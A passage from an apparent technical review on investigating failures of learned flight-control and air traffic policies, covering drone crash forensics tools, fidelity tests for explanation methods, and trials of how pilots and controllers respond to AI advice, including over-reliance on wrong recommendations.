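The number of runs is manageable if few faults are suspected. With ten suspected faults, there are 10 single corrections to test, 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. If a result is close to 5 NM, the investigator should repeat the run with other plausible winds, since a small error in the wind could reverse the finding.

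Some questions will stay open. If the policy had commanded a turn, the pilot might have seen it on a display and flown it by hand. Correcting the radar track alone would then have prevented the loss, and the stale track would pass the "but for" test after all. No recording can settle what a pilot would have done with a message that never appeared, though trials with other pilots in a simulator could show how often they respond. The finding might read:

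Correcting the radar track and engaging the autopilot would together have given 5.5 NM. Either correction alone would have left 2.0 NM, unless the pilot had flown the commanded turn by hand. The recordings do not show whether the pilot would have done so.

### Tracing drone crashes to their cause

Researchers have automated parts of this work for drones, mostly those with conventional control software. *From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes MAYDAY, which traces a crash back to a bug in the program. MAYDAY adds logging to the software before flight and uses a graph of how the drone's control variables depend on one another. After a crash, it finds the controller that went wrong first, follows the graph back to the corrupted variable, and identifies the code that handled it.

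In one accident, the operator compensated for a heavier load by raising a setting that determines how strongly the drone corrects errors in its speed. The drone flew straight without trouble, then lost control after a 90-degree turn. The first sign of trouble came more than 9,000 control cycles after the setting was changed. The program had accepted the new value without checking that it was within a safe range. MAYDAY picked out 89 lines of code, which included the place where this check was missing.

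Kim and colleagues simulated ten accidents based on real bugs in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source control program. For each accident, MAYDAY narrowed the search to between 22 and 137 lines of code, which included the bug every time. When they traced the same accidents without MAYDAY's program log or control graph, they had thousands of blocks of code left to search, compared with between 7 and 50 with MAYDAY. The extra logging produced 1.3 GB of data in 30 minutes.

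These are strong results for software that an engineer can read. The same approach could find a bug in the code around a learned policy, such as the code that should reject an old radar track. It would not find a fault in the policy itself, because no line of code contains the mistake.

MAYDAY works backwards through a log but does not test what would have happened otherwise. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) describes a system that can test this. It separates disturbances such as gusts from the effects of the drone's own motors, so an investigator can change a setting and expose the simulated drone to the same gusts again. To save space, the system runs a model of the drone during flight and records more often when the model and the real drone behave differently.

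In Choi and colleagues' main example, an attacker raises the same kind of setting from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone makes deliveries for days, flying straight or turning gently, until it crashes while making a sharp turn in a strong gust. With the original setting, it would have made the turn despite the wind. But when they replayed the flight without the disturbances, the drone didn't crash either. The setting and the gust therefore both pass the "but for" test.

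Choi and colleagues treat the setting as the root cause, and most investigators would agree, but the test alone does not justify that choice. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) argues that causal equations alone cannot match people's judgements, and adds information about what normally happens. This supports choosing the setting, because wind is normal for a drone and a setting of 5.7 is not. In an aviation investigation, the design specification and operating procedures can define what is normal, so the choice does not depend on the investigator's intuition.

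Choi and colleagues tested RVPLAYER on six vehicles, four of them real, and on recordings of five self-driving journeys. They report that it identified the causes of 1,194 attacks without false positives. It treats something as a root cause if removing it prevents the accident or adding it causes the accident. On the two-fault flight, removing only one fault at a time would not prevent the accident, so neither would be identified as a cause. An investigator would have to remove them together.

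### When the model changed during the flight

*FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) deals with a model that continues to learn in flight. An enemy can exploit this by showing the drone misleading examples. In the paper's main scenario, a drone follows tanks that carry a particular marking and gradually learns to depend on the marking. When the enemy removes it, the drone loses its target and hovers, which makes it easy to shoot down or capture. The copy of the model on the ground does not contain what the drone learned in flight, and investigators may never recover the drone.

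During a flight, FIRA sends selected parts of the updated model to the ground, and data on which software modules are active. After a crash, it reconstructs the chain from the camera through the model to the motors and checks the rebuilt model for tampering. Sending 5% of the model's groups of neurons was enough to detect the tampering.

FIRA correctly attributed 95.8% of 48 simulated crashes to the model. Huang and colleagues say a tampered model caused all 48, so a tool that attributed every crash to the model would have scored 100%. Georgia Tech, where they work, reports that FIRA also distinguished attacks from environmental and mechanical failures. For an investigator, how often FIRA wrongly attributes a crash to a sound model matters at least as much as how often it identifies a bad one.

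The reconstructed chain shows that the model was involved in the crash, but not that it caused the crash. An investigator could test whether it did by replaying the mission with the model as it was before take-off. FIRA is the most relevant of these tools to learned policies, but its models learn from sensor data in flight, and Huang and colleagues do not present them as policies trained with RL.

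### Learning causes from an engine failure

*Causal Learning for Fault and Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Rawal, 2026) applies the PC causal discovery algorithm to data from one real flight in which an unmanned aircraft's engine failed. The data include speed, altitude, attitude and control commands, with each moment labeled as before or after the failure. The study did not involve a learned policy.

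One path in the resulting graph runs from throttle through thrust, airspeed, lift and altitude to engine failure. Another runs from instability in roll and yaw to engine failure. Rawal concludes that the graph gives a mechanistic explanation of how engines fail through several interacting subsystems.

The graph does not support that conclusion. The engine failure was a controlled part of an experiment, so low altitude and instability did not cause it. The causation more likely runs the other way, since an aircraft without power slows down and descends. Some of the other links follow from how Rawal calculated the variables. Lift was the square of airspeed multiplied by the sine of the pitch angle, and thrust was the average of the throttle and the commanded airspeed, so an algorithm could find those relationships whatever happened to the engine.

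Rawal acknowledges that hidden causes could distort the graph, that the algorithm cannot determine the direction of every arrow, and that one flight is too few to generalise from. More flights would not fix the reversed arrows if the label still marked only the periods before and after the failure. An investigator can avoid the error by recording when the experimenter cut the engine and treating the cut as an outside intervention.

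### Risk models and searches for failures

Aviation authorities already use large causal models to study what tends to cause accidents. The Dutch Causal Model for Air Transport Safety (CATS) combines diagrams of accident sequences with fault trees in a single network of probabilities. A fault tree breaks a failure down into the events that could produce it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's Integrated Safety Assessment Model (ISAM) also builds on accident sequences and fault trees. Such models can help an investigator decide which faults to check first, but they cannot identify the cause of a particular loss of separation, because a rare fault may have caused it. Neither model was designed around learned policies, and a new policy has no accident history from which to estimate its failure rates.

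Engineers can also search for failures before they happen. ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems that, like an RL policy, choose actions by their expected long-term value. Engineers calculate those values for its decision tables from a probabilistic model of encounters, instead of training a network by trial and error. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues tested ACAS X with a method called adaptive stress testing. They used RL to control the disturbances in a simulator, such as the other aircraft's manoeuvres, and rewarded likely sequences that ended in a near mid-air collision.

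An investigator could run the same kind of search around a recorded encounter to find out whether the failure was isolated or one of many. Each failure the search finds is a sequence of events, some of which made no difference to the outcome. To separate those events from the causes, the investigator would replay the failure in the same way, making one correction at a time and then combinations of corrections.

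## Testing whether an explanation is true to the policy

An explanation has high *fidelity* if it matches what the policy does, including when the inputs change. Engineers can test this with the network and recorded or simulated traffic before any pilot or controller sees the explanation.

It makes sense to test the explanation method on something simpler than a network first. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes a "white box check", in which engineers apply the method to a transparent model whose reasoning they already know. For the opposite-heading encounter, the model could be a one-line version of the faulty policy that always turns 10° right. This policy ignores the intruder's offset, so the method fails the check if it gives the offset a high score. Even a method that passes by giving it a score of zero may fail on a network.

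### Agreement between a surrogate and the policy

The usual score for a surrogate is the share of test states in which it chooses the policy's action:

agreement = (number of states where π̂(s) = π(s)) / (number of states tested),

where π is the policy and π̂ the surrogate. This average says very little about a policy that seldom manoeuvres. Suppose the policy turns the aircraft in 0.5% of time steps and holds its heading in the rest. A surrogate that always outputs "hold heading" agrees 99.5% of the time and is wrong whenever it matters. Over 10,000 steps it matches 9,950 holds and misses all 50 turns. Another surrogate might reproduce all 50 turns but also turn in 1% of the steps where the policy holds. It would score only 99.0%, so the average ranks it below the useless one.

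Engineers should therefore report agreement separately for each action. The surrogate that always holds would then score 100% on holds and 0% on turns. *ReShap* includes an extreme case, a policy for the video game Ms. Pac-Man that took the same action throughout its recorded play. A surrogate that always chose that action would agree perfectly, but engineers would learn nothing from it.

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, fitted a 100-leaf tree to a PPO policy that reconnects parts of a simulated power grid. They excluded uneventful states by using only moments when at least one line was above 85% of its limit. The tree chose the policy's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and one of the policy's top three in 99.9%. But a single leaf, which always gives the same action, covers 89.6% of the samples. The published comparison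 doesn't include a surrogate that always gives that action, so the 78.3% is hard to interpret.

Where the disagreements occur also matters. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to policies for five simulated drones on a grid. The trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of cases, though each tree needed about 1,800 tests. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred in dense traffic and only 7% when another drone was within two cells. The disagreement rate in these close encounters depends on how common they are. If they make up 7% of all states, the trees disagree with the networks in about 2% of them, the same rate as elsewhere, but if they make up 1%, the rate is about 15%.

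Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes, which gives better evidence than this breakdown. The predicted collision probability for the trees was 0.3%, and the networks collided in 0.2% of episodes. The match was looser for capturing every target, with a predicted probability of 43.8% for the trees and a simulated rate of 48.2% for the networks.

Some disagreements between the surrogate and the policy matter more than others. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) proposes measuring how much worse the surrogate's actions are, using the value function that the system learned in training. In the reward decomposition example, turning 15° instead of 10° lowers the value by 2, and holding lowers it by 51. This measure is only as accurate as the learned values, and a surrogate can score well on it by picking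 equally good actions for different reasons.

A surrogate can perform well without being faithful to the policy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree balanced a pole in all 50 test episodes, but it switched rapidly between fixed levels of force, while the network pushed smoothly. Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree outperformed the policy it was trained to imitate, reaching the three-week limit in 59 of 100 simulated episodes, against 37 for the policy. But the tree relied mainly on which parts of the grid were connected, whereas the policy relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded. The tree may well be the better controller, but an operator could not learn from it why the policy acts as it does.

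Averages also mislead in explanations of single decisions. Many of these explanations fit a simple model, or surrogate, to the policy's behaviour near the current state. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) shows that a surrogate can be accurate on average over that neighbourhood but wrong at the state it is meant to explain. The paper's method forces the surrogate to match the policy at that state. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related problem in networks that predict numbers. Surrogates could match a network closely and still miss what made it better than a simple model, and some predicted the data less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to the data. Such a surrogate is likely to miss a flight policy's rare manoeuvres.

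### How many matching cases are enough

Suppose the surrogate and the policy agree in every one of n test cases. If they really disagree at a rate p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. With no disagreements in 3,000 cases, the upper bound on the true rate is about 0.1%. One disagreement would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

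The cases have to be independent, and successive radar updates in one encounter are not. An engineer who tests 3,000 updates from 100 encounters has closer to 100 independent cases, which gives a bound of about 3%.

The test also has to include enough of the decisions that matter. If the policy turns in 0.5% of steps, 3,000 independent steps contain about 15 turns. Even if the surrogate agrees with the policy on all 15, it could still be wrong in up to 18% of turns. Getting 3,000 turns by random sampling would take about 600,000 steps, so it is much more efficient to select states in which the policy turns and test those separately. The engineer also needs a sample of states in which the policy does not turn, to catch a surrogate that turns too often.

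Even a disagreement rate of 0.1% per manoeuvre is far above the failure rate allowed for flight-critical functions. For large airliners, European and US guidance limits catastrophic failure conditions to less than one per billion flight hours on average. If a policy manoeuvres once an hour, a 0.1% rate means one disagreement every 1,000 hours, a million times that limit. Showing a rate of one per billion hours by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

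A disagreement is not a failure of the aircraft, of course, since the network is still flying. The comparison matters when somebody proves that the surrogate is safe and wants the proof to cover the network. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound for this:

risk of the network ≤ risk of the tree + (number of steps) × (disagreement rate).

With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the second term is 4.2, or 420%, so the bound is useless, as they point out. For that term to add at most 0.1 percentage points, the rate would have to be at most five in a million. Showing this by the rule of three would take 600,000 independent cases without a disagreement.

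### Removing or changing the inputs named as important

Engineers can test an attribution by changing the highest-scoring inputs and seeing how much the policy's output changes, then doing the same with the lowest-scoring inputs. They use this test because an attribution doesn't produce an action to compare with the policy's. If changing the highest-scoring inputs makes no more difference than changing the others, the attribution has failed. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same test for explanations that identify critical moments, measured by how far the agent's performance drops.

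A stricter version checks the size of the change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out a measure called *infidelity*, which treats the attribution as a prediction:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − observed change)².

Suppose a policy turns 10° right when the intruder's offset is 2 NM and holds its heading when the offset is 8 NM. A straight-line explanation that matches both points is that each extra mile reduces the turn by 1.67°. To test it, the engineer moves the intruder from 2 to 4 NM, which should reduce the turn by 3.3°. If the policy still turns 10°, the explanation is wrong at 4 NM, with a squared error of about 11.

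*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attribution methods on four tasks with ordinary numerical inputs. One test replaced the inputs a method scored highest with zero and counted how often the action stayed the same. Another added a little random noise to those inputs and measured the change in the network's output. The table gives results for four of the methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing, combined over different numbers of altered inputs.

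| Method | Action unchanged after masking (lower is better) | Output change after noise (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 5.26 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 5.99 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 6.18 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 4.95 |

TabularSHAP, Xiong and colleagues' own method, ranked first of the seven on masking and fifth on noise. TabularLIME's ranks were the reverse. Xiong and colleagues attribute their method's middling result to the imprecision of noise tests, but masking also has problems. In the opposite-heading encounter, for example, an offset of zero means that the intruder is dead ahead, not that the offset is unknown.

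Rare actions also caused problems in this test. In the game Flappy Bird, the policy did nothing about ten times as often as it flapped. For every method except TabularSHAP, masking the highest-scoring inputs changed the action *less* often than masking the lowest-scoring ones. A flight policy that nearly always holds its heading has an even greater imbalance between actions than the Flappy Bird policy.

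A comparison with random scores makes these tests easier to interpret. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) completely obscured a game screen, then gradually uncovered it, starting with the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest. If the map is faithful, the network's original output should return quickly. They tested 1,000 states in each of four games, and no method was consistently best. Methods that work by blacking out parts of the screen did well when the test also used black, but poorly when it used random colours. In two of the games, when the test used random colours, randomly generated maps did as well as any method at identifying what favoured the chosen action over the others.

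### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation of a network should change if the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and generating the explanation again. If the new explanation looks much the same, the original did not depend on what the network had learned. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, an explanation based on the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do.

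Huber and colleagues found that one method did badly because its maps changed little when they randomised the output layer, which determines the final choice of action. The method had been adding up changes in the outputs for all actions. When the researchers made it consider only the chosen action, its maps depended much more on the weights.

The miss-distance display proposed earlier for controllers would also fail this test, because it describes only the traffic. Controllers could still use the display, but nobody should present it as the policy's reasoning.

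A randomisation test can rule out an explanation method, but passing the test doesn't show that the method is right. Mehmeti and colleagues' saliency scores are gradients, so they would change with the weights, but the score for a no-fly zone that never moved would still be arbitrary. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result also depends on the task and the data. Two methods that engineers might hope to tell apart both passed on specially designed tasks.

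### Stability under small changes

Radar positions contain small errors, and an explanation shouldn't change completely because of them. Xiong and colleagues measure stability as the largest relative change in the explanation divided by the relative change in the input. Suppose noise moves the offset from 2.00 to 2.02 NM (1%) and its score falls from 4 to 2 (50%). The ratio is then 50. On a pole-balancing task, the ratio was about 14 for integrated gradients and about 54 for SARFA.

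If an explanation is unstable, a controller would see the stated reason flicker between radar updates while the advice stays the same. The explanation ought to change near a point where the policy switches from holding to turning, so engineers should test stability by comparing explanations for pairs of inputs that give nearly the same network output. An explanation that never changes would also pass this test, so stability is worth measuring only for methods that pass the other tests.

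### Checking counterfactuals against simulator runs

To test a claim about what would have happened in flight, an engineer simulates an encounter and has the causal model predict the result of a different action. The engineer then runs that action in the simulator with the same wind and crew delay.

A wrong prediction may come from the graph or from the equations, and each needs a different repair. To find out which is wrong, the engineer gives each equation the simulator's true values for its direct causes and examines the remaining error.

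- If the error depends only on those causes, the equation has the wrong form or the wrong coefficients. Refitting it can solve the problem.
- If the error depends on some other variable, the graph lacks an arrow. No amount of refitting with the same inputs will help.
- If changing a supposed cause on its own has no effect in the simulator, the graph probably has an arrow too many.

For example, an analyst might forget that the intruder is moving and write the miss distance as 2·cos θ + 40·sin θ. The graph's arrows are correct, but the model predicts 8.9 NM for a 10° right turn instead of 5.5 NM. The error is the same whenever the offset, gap and turn are the same, so better data would expose it, and correcting the equation would remove it. If the equation is right but the graph leaves out the intruder's turn, which can cut the miss distance to 2.0 NM, as described earlier, the same 10° turn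 gives different results on different runs. The engineer then has to add the missing variable.

Two errors in a model can also cancel each other out. A model that overestimates both the crew's delay and the effect of the turn may still predict the right miss distance, so the engineer should check its predictions of the intermediate variables as well as the final one.

The test encounters should include situations that the policy creates. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) describes a policy that controls a heated fluid. As the policy improved, it merged four circulating cells into two. A model of the fluid trained on random actions had few examples of this pattern in its training data and could not predict it. Random turns in a simulator help to separate causes, but they may never produce the traffic that results from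 a long series of deliberate turns.

Detailed simulation is slow, so it helps to choose the runs well. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) trains a fast model to estimate how close a drone will come to an obstacle, and simulates only the cases that look dangerous. This approach won drone-testing competitions in 2024 and 2025, though its predictions generalized poorly to missions with different flight paths. Cases chosen this way are good for finding errors, but the rule of three doesn't apply because they are not a random sample.

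### Conflicting explanations and shared benchmarks

Different methods often give different reasons for the same decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

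If one method attributes the policy's output to the offset and another attributes it to the gap, an engineer should first check that both explain the same output against the same baseline. If they still disagree, changing each input and running the policy gives better evidence than counting how many methods agree.

Standard tests exist but are not yet routinely used. *XRL-Bench* is open to anyone and includes six environments, all games or simple control tasks. The closest to aviation is Lunar Lander. The recent surrogate studies used their own tasks, so the 97.9% for drones and the 78.3% for the power grid can't be ranked against each other or against the 63.4% that Shefin and colleagues reported for their graphs.

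Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a different kind of benchmark. They would deliberately break an agent, for instance by making a temperature sensor read 5°C too high, and ask an AI coding agent to repair it with the help of an explanation method. They would then compare the repaired agent's performance with that of agents repaired without an explanation. This comparison matters because no explanation method beat the no-explanation baseline in ALMANACS, an earlier benchmark that they cite. They have published the design but no results.

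### Whether fidelity should come before user tests

Huber and colleagues argue that user studies alone may measure only how convincing an explanation looks. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) shows how a user study can miss errors in an explanation. It asked 30 people with RL training to work out an agent's next action from a decision tree, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's output. This measures whether people can read the tree, but even a perfect reading gives the wrong action wherever the tree differs from the policy. Computer tests are also cheaper than recruiting pilots.

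An explanation can be useful without being exact. Rachum and colleagues define understanding a mechanism as being able to fix it when it breaks, and a rough account may be enough for that. Xiong and colleagues give an example from a combat game in which computer-controlled fighters repeated an attack instead of following it with a special move. TabularSHAP explains an imitation of the policy rather than the policy itself, but it pointed to an input that marked the special move as unavailable. Engineers then found a programming error that set this input wrongly after an attack. After they fixed it, the fighters learned the sequence.

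The explanation worked there because engineers could check it before acting on it. A controller with two seconds to accept a turn can't check it, so any reason presented on the display as a description of the network should pass the fidelity tests before a user trial begins. For debugging, a surrogate that is right about most turns may be good enough, as long as engineers confirm each suspected cause on the policy itself before retraining it.

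## Testing whether pilots and controllers decide better

An explanation that passes the fidelity tests can still lead to worse decisions, for instance by taking up seconds that a controller needs for other traffic. A team therefore has to test it with the people who will use the system. The trial should compare their decisions with and without the explanation and must include some wrong advice. Most of the participant studies described so far asked people to predict or rank the behaviour of an agent in a game or simulation, which is a different skill from deciding whether to follow its advice.

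### Why the total score can mislead

Suppose a system gives controllers 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 90) | 80 | 88 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | 6 | 2 |
| Total correct decisions | 86 | 90 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 4 | 8 |

The explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 86 to 90, but controllers also accept twice as much wrong advice. Accepting all the advice without checking it would also give 90 correct decisions, so the total alone is not a good reason to adopt the explanations.

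The explanations have made controllers worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, controllers accept 89% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, a gap of 49 percentage points. With explanations, they accept 98% and 80%, and the gap shrinks to 18 points. Explanations that help people judge advice should widen the gap, but these raise both rates, as merely persuasive explanations would.

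The explanations prevent eight needless rejections but add four dangerous acceptances, so they do more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than twice as bad as rejecting right advice. In conflict resolution it almost certainly is, because a controller who rejects a good turn can usually find another that works, whereas accepting a bad one may cause a loss of separation.

The total share of correct decisions becomes even less informative as the system improves. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong and the acceptance rates stayed the same, explanations would raise that share from 89% to 98% but still double dangerous acceptances.

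### Designing the trial

For encounters like the one between two aircraft on opposite headings, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Build a set of simulated conflicts with other traffic to manage, and fix the advice for each one in advance.
2. Make some of the advice wrong, in ways that the real system could be wrong.
3. Prepare four displays: no advice, advice alone ("Right 10°"), advice with the predicted miss distances, and advice with a reason taken from the network.
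4. Give every controller all four displays, in varying order and with different conflicts each time.
5. Keep the traffic moving while controllers decide, and let them accept, change or reject the advice.

Researchers need the display with advice alone to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the recommendation. The display without advice lets them check whether controllers would do better with no system at all.

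The kind of error in a trial matters as much as the number of errors. A display of miss distances exposes the faulty policy's turn towards an intruder on the right. It does not expose an error caused by old radar positions, because it uses the same positions as the policy. A trial that included only the first kind of error would make the display look safer than it is.

Ten wrong recommendations per display are too few to compare two displays reliably. If controllers accepted four out of ten with one display and eight out of ten with the other, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the display made no difference. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take around 25 wrong recommendations per display. These should be spread over many controllers, because somebody who has just caught an error will probably check the next recommendation more carefully.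 For the same reason, wrong advice should come after a run of good advice, as it would in service.

The team should then measure several things:

- **Acceptance and rejection.** Report the rates for right and wrong advice separately. If a controller changes the advice, score the separation that the changed instruction gives.
- **Response time.** Measure from the moment the advice appears to the moment the controller responds. EASA's timeliness attribute gives no figure in seconds, and these measurements would help an applicant choose one.
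- **Workload.** Combine ratings with performance on the controller's other tasks. In *Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters*, perceived workload fell by similar amounts in two groups and did not track their gains in performance.
- **Awareness of the traffic.** Pause the simulation, blank the screen and ask where the aircraft are and which will conflict next. Asking controllers how aware they feel measures something else.
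- **Stated trust.** Record it, but don't treat a rise as an improvement unless decisions improve too.

Ratings of a display depend partly on who gives them. In *Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments*, 15 active controllers from Maastricht evaluated a display that explained an automated system's plans. Their evaluations correlated with their attitudes to new technology, so it makes sense to record those attitudes before a trial.

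### Controllers who saw more and accepted less

MAHALO, a European project on conflict resolution, came close to this design. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested three levels of explanation with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, but later excluded two because of faulty data. The lowest level showed only the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest level also gave a text explanation that included the system's target miss distance.

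Some of the advice matched each controller's own earlier solutions, and some matched the group's. The rest came from a conventional avoidance algorithm whose settings an RL agent had tuned to prevent losses of separation and keep detours short.

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation, but they found no significant overall effect, and the trend was in the opposite direction. They suggest this is because a controller who can see the target distance can also see that it differs from their own preference. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual separation was close to the RL-tuned target typically left it unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 NM.

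This is good evidence that the controllers understood and used the explanation, but it doesn't show that they decided better, because Westin and colleagues don't report testing any deliberately unsafe advice. The RL-tuned advice aimed for distances of 6.6 to 10.7 NM, so a controller who changed the distance was expressing a preference rather than correcting a mistake. In the Italian trial, controllers also couldn't reject the advice outright.

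### Short displays preferred to long ones

ARTIMATION, another European project, compared three ways of displaying a search algorithm's solutions. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, call the simplest one the "black box". It showed the new routes, the instructions in order and the minimum distance between the aircraft. A "heat map" added coloured areas showing where each aircraft could safely go, and a "storyboard" showed the solution step by step, with alternatives and the last safe moment to act.

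All 11 experts, most of them instructors, preferred the black box, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Six of the ten students also preferred it. The experts worried that the heat map would cover important information on the radar screen and that the storyboard would hold their attention for too long.

Even the black box included the predicted minimum distance, which is the figure a controller needs to judge a solution. The experts were therefore choosing between a short explanation and two long ones, so the result doesn't show that they rejected explanation itself.

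The preference also does not show which display led to better decisions, because Hurter and colleagues measured work performance with a questionnaire that asked participants to estimate how much the tool would help them. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. A measure of brain activity even suggested that experts' immediate reaction was most favourable to the storyboard, although that difference was not statistically significant.

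The TAPAS project is the most relevant to learned policies, because both of its prototypes used RL. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-day simulation of airspace managed from Madrid, in which Spanish controllers used one of the prototypes. The prototype listed each conflict, the expected separation and a ranking of possible actions, but did not explain how the policy had chosen them. The controllers wanted less on the screen, preferably a single solution by default, with others available on request. They often accepted a solution they would not have chosen themselves, as long as it resolved the conflict.

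The other prototype planned delays a day in advance to keep too many flights from entering a sector at once, and it explained the policy through a decision-tree surrogate. Its users had far more time, but they still found the step-by-step detail excessive for daily work. They asked to see effects instead, such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. They also said they already trust an algorithm that assigns delays without explanations, because it works.

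SESAR JU, the European partnership that funded the project, announced that the tests showed how explainable AI can improve trust. Valle and colleagues support a weaker claim, since they did not compare the prototypes with and without explanations and concluded that users need to trust the system more than they need explanations of it. SESAR JU's *Explainability and Trust* is closer to their findings because it gives explanations a role mainly in certification and training.

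### Noticing that the system is wrong

TAPAS also included runs in which the researchers made the conflict-resolution system malfunction while it acted by itself and the controller monitored it. The controllers noticed every malfunction and took over. This is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues do not report how many controllers or runs this involved, and they expected the result because the controllers were so experienced. The controllers feared that years of monitoring would erode the skills needed to take over.

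*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) studied how controllers diagnose mistakes. The controllers commented aloud as they watched the Bluebird project's two prototype agents, one based on rules and the other on optimisation. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision, and it also showed the optimising agent's plans.

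These markings helped the controllers see, for example, that the rule-based agent was reacting to one aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots, which they considered negligible. In another case, they could not work out why the agent was still steering an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. The optimising agent's complete plans were useful but took more effort to interpret. The controllers trusted an agent less when it repeated a mistake. A good explanation should have this effect if the agent is performing badly.

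Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The controllers observed and did not have to accept or reject anything under time pressure, and the study had no version without the markings for comparison.

### One flawed recommendation to airline pilots

The most direct evidence on following wrong advice comes from airline pilots choosing where to divert. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) divided 32 professional pilots equally among four versions of a decision aid. The first gave only information about nearby airports. The second recommended up to three airports in an emergency and used yellow and red highlights to mark the criteria each one barely met or failed. The third made no recommendations but highlighted possible problems throughout the flight. The fourth combined the second and third. The airports were ranked by a hand-tuned formula, not a learned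 policy.

Each pilot flew three simulated emergencies. In the last one, Hamburg airport closed an hour before landing, and the system recommended diverting to Hanover without accounting for everyone else bound for Hamburg who would want to land there too. Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Version | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
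| Information only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations with highlights | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The difference between the first two rows is statistically significant on the one-sided test that Zhang and colleagues used, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimated risk was six times as high with recommendations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 39 times.

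The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only what its table showed. Six of the eight still overlooked the traffic, so a general warning about what a system leaves out may do little once a plausible recommendation is on the screen. The other two, who did think of the traffic, had both set the recommendations aside and generated their own options.

The system highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a good alternative. Many pilots who saw the red highlight found the wet runway hard to ignore, even though they considered it harmless. Pilots with the information-only version dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it.

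Recommendations did not reliably save time either. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those without. In a medical emergency, pilots with recommendations alone were not clearly faster than those with information alone. Pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this difference is weak. Many pilots with both had already picked an airport during normal flight and used the recommendation to confirm it, whereas those with recommendations alone had to start by checking the recommendation.

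In interviews, only three pilots asked why the system had made a particular recommendation. Seventeen wanted to know what its figures took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of explanations, because the recommendations always came with highlights. Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier research is more useful for judging that effect. They find that explanations have often led people, sometimes even experts in the subject, to trust a system blindly. Some evidence points the other way, including an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance under certain conditions. Almost all of this research tested laypeople on simple, artificial tasks, so it shows that the danger is real but not how large it would be in a control room.

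There is less evidence from air combat. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated a language model's answers to questions about tactics. They all gave it the highest rating for speed, but ratings from three people cannot show that a pilot would fight better with the tool.

### Engagement against distraction

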